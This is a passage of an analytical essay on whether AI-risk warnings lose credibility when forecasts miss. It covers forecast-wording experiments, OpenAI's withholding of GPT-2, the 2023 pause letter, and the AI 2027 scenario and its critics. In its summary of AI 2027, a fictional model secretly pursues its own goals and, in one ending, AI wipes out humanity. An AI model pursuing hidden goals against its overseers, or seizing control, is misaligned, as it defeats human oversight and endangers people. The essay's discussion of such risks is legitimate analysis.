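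The wording mattered most when the forecast went against the usual choice. When protection cost 75 tokens, people normally took the risk, so such a forecast was a warning to pay for protection. Players paid 88% of the time if they saw the probability and 62% if they saw only the recommendation. When the forecast supported the usual choice, the recommendation did slightly better than the probability, at 86% against 81%. Showing both came close to the better result in each case, at 82% and 83% respectively.

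False alarms explain part of the gap. Bolton and Katok counted as a false alarm any forecast that pointed to the wrong choice in hindsight, including those that had advised taking a risk just before a loss. They estimated that each one lowered the odds that players would depart from their usual choice when a forecast called for it. The odds fell by about 5% if players saw the probability and by about 9% if they saw only the recommendation. However, players also learned over the 100 rounds to follow such forecasts more often.

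A plain recommendation sounds certain, so a false alarm makes it look wrong, whereas a player who read "80%" already knew that the loss might not happen. Players who stop believing the forecast go back to their usual choice, which would explain why false alarms hurt warnings more than they hurt reassurances. Most people usually do nothing in particular about AI, so by the same reasoning, lost credibility would harm those who call for action more than those who say none is needed.

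Explaining how a recommendation was calculated did not work as a substitute for giving the probability. Bolton and Katok told some players how they had derived it from the cost and the probability, and found little evidence that this helped. LeClerc tried both a mathematical explanation and an appeal to long-run savings, and neither improved trust or decisions. These explanations covered the recommendations in general, before anyone had seen one fail, so they did not test Mackie's advice to explain a particular false alarm afterwards.

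### Words or numbers

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described lava reaching 3.5 kilometres from the volcano as "unlikely", as having a "20% likelihood", or with both the word and the number. The lava then went further than that. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning the outcome.

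The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost the least when the forecast gave only a number and the most when it gave only a word. The volcanologist also lost significantly more credibility when "unlikely" was placed before "20% likelihood" than when the number was given alone. Jenkins and colleagues think many people take "unlikely" to mean almost impossible. In earlier studies, people asked to complete a sentence about how far a flood was "unlikely" to reach tended to choose a distance greater than any in the data they had seen. In two further experiments, a range of probabilities protected credibility as well as a single figure did.

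This supports using numbers, but the volcano study tested a reassuring forecast followed by a disaster. A false alarm is the opposite case, and Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that it can reverse the result. Participants read that a financial adviser had called a large rise in a share price "unlikely" or had given it "about a 20% chance". They found the adviser who used the number more credible if the price rose, as in the volcano study, but the one who said "unlikely" more credible if it fell.

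Collins and Mandel attribute this to where the wording directs attention. "Unlikely" suggests that the event will not happen and should not be counted on, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility that it will. People then give credit to whichever wording pointed towards the outcome. For a likely event, the choice between "likely" and "about a 70% chance" made no difference, whether or not the event occurred.

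A person who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance by some date may therefore lose more credibility if the date passes without one than a person who called it unlikely. This is not a good reason to prefer "unlikely", because the word hardly works as a warning and the volcano study suggests that it would damage credibility most if the catastrophe came. The share-price result may also not apply to dangers, since participants were reading about a chance of profit. Collins and Mandel recommend separating the forecast from the advice, using a number for the forecast and a reasoned argument for what to do about it. A campaigner could then say that the chance is 20% and argue separately that this is enough to justify a law.

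### A single forecast, years ahead

None of these experiments closely resembles a forecast about AI several years away. The road managers had 60 nights and the token players 100 rounds, and both saw the outcome each time, so they could learn that a danger with a 30% chance usually does not happen. Someone who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2027 gets a single outcome after a long wait. The volcano study did use a single forecast, but participants only imagined that two years had passed and went straight to the next screen.

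A real delay gives people time to forget the stated probability, even if they heard it. If they forget it, the probability would protect the forecaster's credibility only among people who could look up the original wording. The experiments also gave each participant only one forecaster, so they cannot show whether careful wording still protects a forecaster's credibility when others are confidently naming dates.

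They also leave open how people react when a forecaster moves the date, and whether publishing a range of years from the beginning would help. Researchers could test whether stating a probability protects a long-range forecaster's credibility by giving one group a forecast with only a date and another group the same date with its probability, then interviewing both after the date passes. They would also need a group that received no forecast, because other news about AI over those years could change people's trust too.

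## AI warnings and the first charges of crying wolf, 2019 to early 2025

Before any widely known forecast included a year, critics were accusing AI researchers of crying wolf. The early warnings described what AI might do, or what companies and governments should do about it. They did not include a date for the harm, and readers often made their own assumptions about when it would come.

### The model that OpenAI held back

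In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could write a page or so of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such programs to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and produce spam. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because of its "concerns about malicious applications". It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the work.

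The description of GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release" came from headlines, which turned OpenAI's uncertainty into a definite claim of danger. The announcement did not make that claim. The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), in The Independent, attributed the phrase to the developers. According to The Next Web, OpenAI said that it was not sure the model was safe, but did not know it to be dangerous. VentureBeat reported that two OpenAI researchers told a panel they were not highly confident people would use the model for more good than harm.

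Other researchers mocked or criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold the large model. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, pointed out that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the model before any researchers he knew of. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip-maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post Zeus News reproduces, thought OpenAI's staff might be genuinely worried, but he saw no point in withholding a model that dozens of other labs could match in a month or two.

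Of these critics, only LeCun addressed whether the danger was real, and he did so in a joke. Gardner and Anandkumar objected to how OpenAI had publicised the model, and Lipton doubted that the precaution would work. Gardner's complaint about the journalists would still have applied if spammers had started using GPT-2 within weeks. A source can therefore lose credibility among its peers before anyone knows whether its warning was right.

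### What happened after the release

In May 2019 OpenAI switched from withholding the model to what it called a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review. It published increasingly large versions while selected research institutions studied the full one, then released the largest in November. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, so OpenAI judged that publishing it would add little risk. Extremism researchers had got the model to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

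OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is easier to judge than many precautions because the company later released the model, and the disaster in the headlines still did not follow. By contrast, nobody could undo the repairs for the year 2000 bug to see what would have happened without them. The delay in releasing GPT-2 may have given people time to prepare, but it was not the only thing preventing a flood of convincing fake news.

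Jack Clark, who had defended the decision in 2019 as OpenAI's policy director, reviewed it five years later, when he worked at Anthropic, a rival AI company. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, writes that all four kinds of misuse did happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later, and that they had so far mattered less than he expected. Probably the most disruptive use was churning out low-grade web pages to make money, which OpenAI had not listed. He also thinks his team had imagined misuse by people as skilled as themselves. In practice, misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use.

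OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was right about the kinds of harm but wrong about how soon they would come and how serious they would be. It was not strictly a false alarm, because OpenAI had given no date. Clark concludes that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record on timing, scale and severity, which he calls a big problem when they use those forecasts to justify current policy. As a result, by 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide, and preferred a few measures that would be useful however AI developed, such as government monitoring of what AI systems can do.

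Withholding GPT-2 may also have been counterproductive. In 2019 OpenAI believed that doing so would initially limit how many organisations copied the model, but Clark now suspects that it encouraged copies because other researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. He has no comparable case to test this against, but at least three similar models followed.

The Decoder repeated the misquotation in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model. It recalled that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" and that the industry had not taken the claim seriously, but added that this time there was real evidence, because Mythos had found thousands of security flaws in operating systems and browsers. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, though some doubted the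 most alarming claims. So GPT-2 had become the standard comparison, but experts still took the new warning seriously when they had evidence to examine.

### Who gains from a short timeline

Anandkumar suspected OpenAI of seeking attention. In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a similar charge about forecasts of AGI. Her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* argues that people have a financial incentive to predict that AI will arrive soon. An AI project seems worth more if success is near, so its leaders have a reason to exaggerate how likely that is. One of her examples is the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. His project later won a very large grant from the European Union, but no such brain existed by 2019.

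Taylor also describes an AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would help others build it sooner. A colleague of hers said this would make a very good lie, because nobody could disprove it.

Her argument is a reason to give less weight to a short timeline from someone who profits from it. If people would announce the same date with or without good evidence, a listener learns little from hearing it. But the date may still be correct. Researchers also had incentives to stay quiet, as the reception of GPT-2 had shown five months earlier. The secrecy is a more serious problem than the financial motive, because outsiders could check the reasons for a timeline if they were published, whatever the forecaster's motives.

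### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI scientists and company heads, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

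Neither document contains a prediction that AI was an immediate danger, though critics later treated both as if they did. The six months in the letter are the length of the proposed pause, not a deadline for catastrophe, and the extinction statement has no dates. The laboratories did not pause, and by early 2025 they had released more powerful systems without a disaster on that scale. At a conference in December 2024, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

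Under the cost-loss rule, a signatory could reasonably ask for a pause to remove even a 1% chance of catastrophe. A signatory who put the chance that low would have expected no catastrophe in 2024, so its absence is hardly evidence against them.

The critics' reading is still understandable. People rarely demand that a whole industry stop "immediately" because of something they think has a 1% chance of happening, so readers could fairly infer that the signatories thought the danger was close. The letter included no probability that would have corrected that impression. Some signatories probably did think the danger was close, but so many people signed for so many reasons that readers cannot tell from the letter what probability any one of them had in mind.

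### A warning about disbelief in 2028

In mid-2023, soon after the extinction statement, a member of the AI safety community argued on an online forum that its publicity may have been "too successful too soon". The author thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's ordinary benefits and harms but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would start to look silly while the real danger was still approaching. Political leaders who had staked their reputations on the first warning would be harder to persuade of the second, when their support mattered most.

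The post advised campaigners to say openly that the danger might be more than a decade away, and to explain that the work had to begin early because it would take a long time. It also advised them to stay on good terms with researchers working on present harms such as bias, who were likely to look right in five years' time.

One reply was that AI would keep improving visibly even if the worst danger was decades away. People in 2033 would be surrounded by impressive systems and expect further progress, so they would not think the campaigners of 2023 had been foolish. The author called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another reader expected the same progress to have the opposite effect, because people who used AI every day without harm would conclude that it was safe. Both could be right, since people impressed by AI's abilities may more readily believe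 that it could become dangerous, while those who have used it safely for years may feel less urgency. The credibility of a warning depends both on whether people believe the threat exists and on whether they see a need to act on it now.

Another commenter questioned whether failed predictions harm movements much at all. Campaigners had warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and of climate disaster since the 1990s, the commenter argued, and many people still took them seriously although the worst had not happened. The commenter asked for systematic historical research into movements that had warned of disaster for many years, both those that lost the public's attention and those that kept it, and invited more examples. Another reader offered the American dispute over net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. This reader thought opponents of repeal had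 made specific predictions that were almost entirely wrong, but had seen no serious consequences for those opponents.

Systematic research is necessary because both readers drew their examples from memory, and a movement that lost its audience in 1975 is unlikely to come to mind in 2023. The nuclear and climate campaigns also warned mostly of a continuing risk, not of a catastrophe by a set year, so they provide little evidence of how missing a date affects credibility. The net neutrality dispute is the closer comparison because the predictions made in it were specific enough to be proved wrong. But the evidence is one reader's impression, and nobody in that dispute had to persuade the public of a danger it had never seen.

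### Whether earlier panics were different

By early 2025 people were making two versions of the charge. One was that every new technology frightens people. The investor Sarah Guo had said at the same conference as Roose that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The other, which Roose made, was that AI campaigners in particular had a record of failed alarms. A second forum essay, published in January 2025, responded to both.

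Its author looked for historical predictions that trains or electricity would destroy humanity and found none. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers protested about overhead wires after an electrocuted lineman hung burning above the street, but these were fears of local harm. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he believed it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists reviewed the danger and agreed that there was none. The author looked for similar reassurance about AI but could not find it, because many leading researchers in the field were worried.

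This is a good answer to Guo. When specialists agree that a fear is baseless, its failure to come true is little evidence against a fear that many specialists share. However, credible people have also given warnings of mass death that did not come true. The essay's list of panics omits the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote about populations and predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many experts also expected another nuclear war, which the essay mentions, but it credits international cooperation with preventing one.

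To answer the second version of the charge, the author examined several articles and posts that accused campaigners of crying wolf, and found that none cited a specific failed prediction. The author then asked on Twitter for examples of dated predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong. No reply met that standard. The closest cases were of other kinds:

- The Future Society, a policy non-profit, had proposed strict controls in 2023 on models trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download, without evident catastrophe.
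- StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that models above the same threshold risked causing extinction, and later removed the claim from its website. The author could not confirm this.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had long warned that AI could improve itself rapidly and overpower humanity at any point, but had repeatedly refused to say when.

The search was narrow, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the author admitted that most followers were on the author's side of the debate. Excluding policy proposals also made the result more favourable. People who propose a threshold have judged that models above it need control, even though they are not making a prediction. When such models turn out to be harmless, listeners have some reason to doubt that judgement. The author partly accepted this, calling the low threshold a mistake that contributed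 to the cry-wolf effect.

Even a perfect search would have given only weak evidence of campaigners' good judgement, because they had made few predictions that could have failed by then. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years. According to the essay, nobody can fairly accuse him of crying wolf until 2043. For the same reason, his forecast could not earn him much credit for accuracy by 2025.

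### Warnings without a date

A quiet period should lower belief in a warning more if the danger was supposed to come soon. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that if it is real, it is equally likely to strike in any year of a stated period. After five quiet years, belief should fall to 33% if the period was ten years, but only to 47% if it was 50 years. If the warning gave no period, the listener cannot do this calculation, and the forecaster can always say the danger is still to come.

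Leaving out the date protects a forecaster from listeners who check the wording, but much less from those who remember only the general message. OpenAI and the signatories of the pause letter and the extinction statement named no year for a disaster, yet critics still held it against them that none had happened. An undated warning may even be harder to defend than a dated one, because the forecaster cannot reply that the predicted year has not yet come.

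Yudkowsky's position shows why some people still leave out the date. If AI could go from harmless to uncontrollable within weeks, there might be few earlier signs for estimating the year, and an invented date would mislead people. The 2025 essay called this a catch-22, since listeners are also entitled to distrust a prediction of disaster that forecasters can postpone forever. They can only judge the argument itself, and most of them lack the time and training to do so.

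A forecaster can make a warning checkable without predicting when the catastrophe will happen. OpenAI could have predicted how often readers would mistake machine-written news for the real thing, or what would have to improve before spammers found such text worth using. Clark says that his team compared synthetic news articles with real ones, which helped to base the discussion on facts, but ran too few experiments on the other misuses it had listed. Results of this kind arrive within months, so a forecaster can build a record before any catastrophe. They would show whether the forecaster understands the steps that lead up to it, though not whether the final step is likely.

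The 2025 essay advised campaigners to stress their uncertainty and make fewer, less specific forecasts. One reader objected that hedged language rarely produces urgent political action and said campaigners should state their real estimates. This reader's was a roughly 90% chance of doom if anyone builds AGI. The reader accepted that people would accuse them of crying wolf if humanity survived. But the estimate applies only if AGI is built, so a few years without AGI or catastrophe would not test it.

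The essay did accept one deadline. It granted that if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years, by 2035, it would be fair to say that the safety community had cried wolf. Three months later, *AI 2027* gave the public a much earlier year to remember.

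## The AI 2027 scenario and the verdicts of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human abilities before the end of 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario of the following five years had held up fairly well. His four co-authors included Eli Lifland, who ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

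The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 the AI assistants on sale are unreliable and few people use them, though more specialised programs are starting to change how programmers and researchers work. By late 2025 OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world. Its next model, Agent-1, takes about 200 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 did. Each model then helps to build its successor, until in 2027 AI does AI research better than people can. OpenBrain's staff discover that a later model, Agent-4, is pursuing its own goals. The story has two endings: in one the company slows down and keeps control, and in the other it races on and AI eventually wipes out humanity.

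AI 2027 said it was aiming for accuracy and not recommending either course. It compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go if it began in 2027, and called it impossible but worth attempting. It argued that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right.

### What the authors meant by 2027

When the authors published the scenario on 3 April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a blog post answering the organisation's first critics, explains part of the difference. If a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest would each delay AI, and each had a 30% chance of happening, none would appear in a story made up of the most likely events. But if the three were independent, there would be a 66% chance of at least one happening,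 so the most likely story is faster than the authors expected events to be.

Lifland later wrote that the scenario had been at roughly his 80th percentile for speed, meaning he saw about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. If 2027 passes without such progress, people who heard "20%" would have little reason to trust him less, but they would have good reason if they had heard "90%".

Many readers took the scenario as a near-certain prediction. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes it as asserting that superintelligent AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. El Louadi submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, nine days after the scenario's authors had added a note to the front page of their website "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, they wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their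 modal (single most likely) year and that their median estimates had been later.

The authors had already said this elsewhere, including on their blog, but the note appeared on the front page more than seven months after the scenario was published. Someone who had read the scenario in April and remembered the title had no reason to go back and look for the note.

### A much larger audience than expected

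Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Kokotajlo appeared on a New York Times podcast and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show. Members of the team gave talks at Harvard and at OpenAI. A video about the scenario later drew millions of views.

Lifland said the team had expected far fewer readers and had spent most of its effort on attracting readers. He thought they should perhaps have spent more time considering what would happen if they succeeded. The original wording might have been enough for a few hundred specialists, who would look up the footnotes and knew the difference between a mode and a median.

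### The model behind the date

Nearly 200 pages of research supported the scenario, including a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. A computational physicist who writes as titotal had planned to ignore the scenario and wait for its predictions to fail, but he examined the model's code when the scenario kept spreading.

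The model extended a trend in the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that AI can complete 80% of the time. In spring 2025 that length was about 15 minutes, and the authors assumed it would first double in 4.5 months. They gave roughly a 40% chance to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

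On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length in under four years, whatever the starting point. When another reader changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit the evidence. Their dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never, though most were within ten years.

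The most damaging finding for trust was that the model had not produced the curve in a chart the authors had published. The chart showed AI's past progress running smoothly into their forecast, and two of them had shared versions of it when new results came out, as weak evidence that they were on track. Lifland confirmed that they had drawn the curve to give a rough sense of the forecast, and agreed after checking that it did not represent the model well. Most readers could never have tested the equations. They could see whether new points fell on the curve, but they could learn almost nothing about the forecast from that comparison.

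Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that their forecast, despite its faults, was the best available. They first replied that his criticisms would not significantly change their median, but later amended the reply to say that a significant change was plausible. Lifland had meanwhile built a new version of the model, which made his median date for a superhuman coder about two years later, moving it to 2030 in the version he preferred.

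This exchange should have made readers trust the authors' honesty more and their precision less. They paid a critic and published his corrections, whereas the forecasters Tetlock studied explained their errors away. But the dispute took place on specialist forums, so probably few of the million visitors followed it. It also did not show that 2027 was wrong, because a poor model can produce a correct date by luck.

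### Whether the title spent credibility

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt expected none of the scenario's dramatic events to happen. He worried that in 2028 people would treat AI safety as they had treated the 2012 apocalypse theory in 2013. Lifland called this "a very reasonable concern". He said the team should probably have made its uncertainty clearer at the start or, when Kokotajlo's median changed to 2028, moved the story to a later year.

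Lunt doubted that more disclaimers would have helped. He said the scenario already had several, but its statistics, footnotes and academic appearance contradicted them, and a detailed story sounds more confident than its authors are. Lifland worried that if he stressed how much of the work was guesswork, general readers might conclude that it was useless, although he thought it quite informative. Both concerns seem justified. The experiments with road salt and volcanoes suggest that stating a probability does more for trust than admitting doubt in general terms, so putting "about a one-in-five chance" beside the title might have served the authors better than another paragraph on uncertainty, though nobody tested this.

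Yudkowsky, who had long refused to give a date himself, objected to the title. He wrote that choosing it had sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of "more cooperative actors". The authors replied that they would probably have changed it if he had complained before publication. Kokotajlo said he had wanted the title "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". In hindsight, he thought that of his three favourite titles, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

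Others defended the title. One commenter thought no alternative would have attracted as much attention. Another argued that a later year in the title would not have protected anyone, because few people will hold the date against the authors if AI is still advancing rapidly at the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would look just as bad if it has stalled. This argument leaves out the case where AI keeps improving quickly but nothing in 2027 resembles the story, in which people could be impressed by AI and still laugh at the forecast.

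### GPT-5 and the White House

Verdicts on the scenario came before 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after heavy promotion. According to Obsolete, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but users ran into bugs and temporarily lost access to older models they liked, and many felt, "perhaps unfairly", that it was a step backward.

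Two days later David Sacks, a technology investor who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted a long statement on X. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised its main message as good news that no single AI model was likely to dominate. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced it in full in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. He said the prediction had been that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were good at different things. He added that AI still could not set its own objectives and needed people to prompt it and check its work.

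Sacks qualified this by writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that there was no guarantee the balance between companies would last. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was less cautious and called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

The AI companies had done much to create the expectations that GPT-5 disappointed. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman wrote in January that he was confident about building AGI, and by August was saying that the term was not useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues had opened their scenario by citing the heads of three AI companies, who all predicted AGI within five years. When the companies' sales talk proved exaggerated, however, Sacks and Krishnan declared that the people warning of danger were wrong.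 The blame spilled over from the companies to their critics more easily because both had been saying that AGI was near.

### Why a forecast for 2027 could not fail in 2025

Sacks reasoned that companies could not keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. His reasoning is sound, and it shows that no take-off had happened by August 2025. *AI 2027* had not predicted one by then. In its scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027, and its model has AI speeding up AI research by only about 10% in 2025. For the middle of 2025, it described assistants that impress in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks, which is roughly what disappointed users were complaining about.

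The close competition between companies was better evidence against the scenario. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but in August 2025 it was hard to say which real company was ahead. An early critic had already told the authors that they were too quick to assume a single leader. They replied that once AI was doing the research, even a lead of a few months would become a large gap in ability. So the even race in 2025 counted somewhat against their picture of the industry, but was weak evidence about the date.

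Simple arithmetic shows how far a disappointing model should have moved a reasonable listener. Suppose the listener gave the scenario's timing a 20% chance. If it was right, there was perhaps a 60% chance that the big release of August 2025 would look like a modest step, and if it was wrong, a 90% chance. After the disappointment the listener's estimate should be

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14.

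These figures are invented, but a fall from 20% to 14% is far from proof that the scenario was wrong. For the estimate to fall from 20% to 1%, a modest release would have to be about 25 times as likely if the scenario was wrong as if it was right. A single product launch is rarely such strong evidence, especially when many of the complaints were about bugs and missing features.

Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within months, he was right that AGI had not arrived, though few people had forecast that it would. If he meant within two or three years, he was calling the forecast wrong before that time had passed. Policy for the next decade depends on this longer forecast, which the evidence had not disproved.

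AI 2027 could still be proved wrong later, and its authors had made bets with sceptics. One sceptic would win $100 if there was no superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Another had bet that the scenario would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, with judging due in April 2028. AI 2027's predictions for 2025 could be checked sooner, and people graded them in 2026.

Marcus made better arguments than the officials in an essay against short timelines that he drafted in the summer of 2025. He wrote that forecasts of two to three years did not "pass the sniff test", because language models still failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and nobody had a principled way to fix this. He thought it laughable to expect all such problems to be solved within three years. His argument is about how the models work rather than how one product was received,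 so people can check it as each weakness disappears or persists. But it is also a forecast about the same three years, so nobody could check whether it was right in 2025 either.

Marcus wanted the opposite policy from Sacks. He thinks that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 or 20 years is not much time. He fears that people will have stopped listening by the time real AGI arrives.

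### What the safety advocates said in December

In late 2025, Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing for MIT Technology Review, interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety. The disappointment had not changed their view of the danger, but most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year, and some were relieved. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher.

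Toner thought that the most aggressive forecasts were setting up a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She expected it to hurt the credibility even of people who were worried about AI but had never named an early date, as Krueger also feared. She agreed that AI was urgent, and pointed out how much timelines had shortened across the field since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. People who had once expected AGI to take many decades now mostly expected it to take between a few years and 20. A slip from 2027 to 2030 is small compared with that change, but outsiders will notice the slip because a year in a title is easier to remember than a shift in expert opinion.

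Russell's reply that the case "isn't about imminence" does more to protect the argument than the credibility of its advocates, because other prominent advocates had told the public that the danger was imminent. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told a reporter in 2025 that the world was two years away from something it could lose control over. People who remember that remark will not be impressed to hear in 2028 that the date was never essential.

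Kokotajlo defended the date itself, telling Lovely that specific forecasts were worth making even though they invited ridicule. He complained that critics exaggerated his views, and called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". His defence is strong on how people learn about the future, because a forecast too vague to be proved wrong teaches them nothing. But the ridicule also falls on people who did not choose to risk it, including those Toner was worried about, and Kokotajlo could not accept it on their behalf.

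### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, took its date partly from the scenario. The author called the proposal a kind of collective "stop loss order", after an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if its price falls too far. It is meant to settle the decision before people are tempted to wait longer. The author expected them to say that AGI would take "maybe a little longer than we once thought", and then to give fresh assurances that it was just around the corner.

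The author also foresaw a version of the preparedness paradox. If 2027 passed quietly, campaigners could say that the scenario's popularity had changed what happened, and carry on as before. The author therefore asked people to agree in advance on what they would expect to see if the scenario had changed events and if the forecast had been wrong. For example, if the scenario had frightened people into slowing down, there should be laws, cancelled projects or delayed models. Without such signs, it is more likely that the forecast set its dates too early.

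The first commenter to reply objected to the year, saying that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so about 80% of registered predictions did not imply anything terrible by 2028. The commenter argued that judging all the predictions by *AI 2027* would mean judging the majority by the most aggressive one. Another reader predicted that the test would not settle the dispute, since in 2028 each side would believe that events had proved it right.

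A third commenter drew a narrower lesson that both sides could accept. Surprising forecasts attract more attention than ordinary ones, so people who follow AI through social media will mostly see the early dates and take them for the typical view. If 2028 looks much like 2025, they should rely less on forecasts that go viral. That would not be a reason to distrust the less exciting forecasts, but people who saw only the viral ones have no way of knowing that the others existed.

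### Whether lost credibility changed policy

Kokotajlo told Lovely that AI policy seemed to be getting worse, and Lovely wrote that Washington was overreacting to short-term failures to live up to the hype. If so, the missed expectations of August did political harm, though the order of events suggests that they did less than Lovely's account implies.

According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and three days later signed one that effectively ended the testing requirements. Both actions came more than two months before *AI 2027* appeared and more than six months before GPT-5, the model that supposedly proved the warnings wrong. Krishnan, who came to the government from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was "a key architect" of its AI Action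 Plan, according to Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, describes the plan's launch on 23 July, two weeks before GPT-5 was released.

The officials later gave different reasons for the same conclusion. In September Krishnan defined the race with China as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). In November Sacks blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, 2025). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race (Fortune, 2026). None of these arguments depends on AGI being far away, and a government that thought AGI was two years off might race even harder.

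After Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, Trump tried to achieve the same thing by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The order followed the disappointment over GPT-5, but it continued the earlier effort in Congress.

The two advisers already opposed regulation, so the failed forecast probably did not change their minds. They found the disappointment useful, much as opponents of climate policy had found the quiet outcome of Y2K useful. The failure may still have influenced undecided people. A member of Congress who was considering support for a safety law could have taken Krishnan's "proven wrong" as a reason to drop it, but nobody surveyed legislators before and after August. The public record is mixed. California enacted the first major American AI safety law, SB 53, in September 2025, weeks after Sacks's post, and Lovely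 found new interest in the risks of AGI among some members of Congress.

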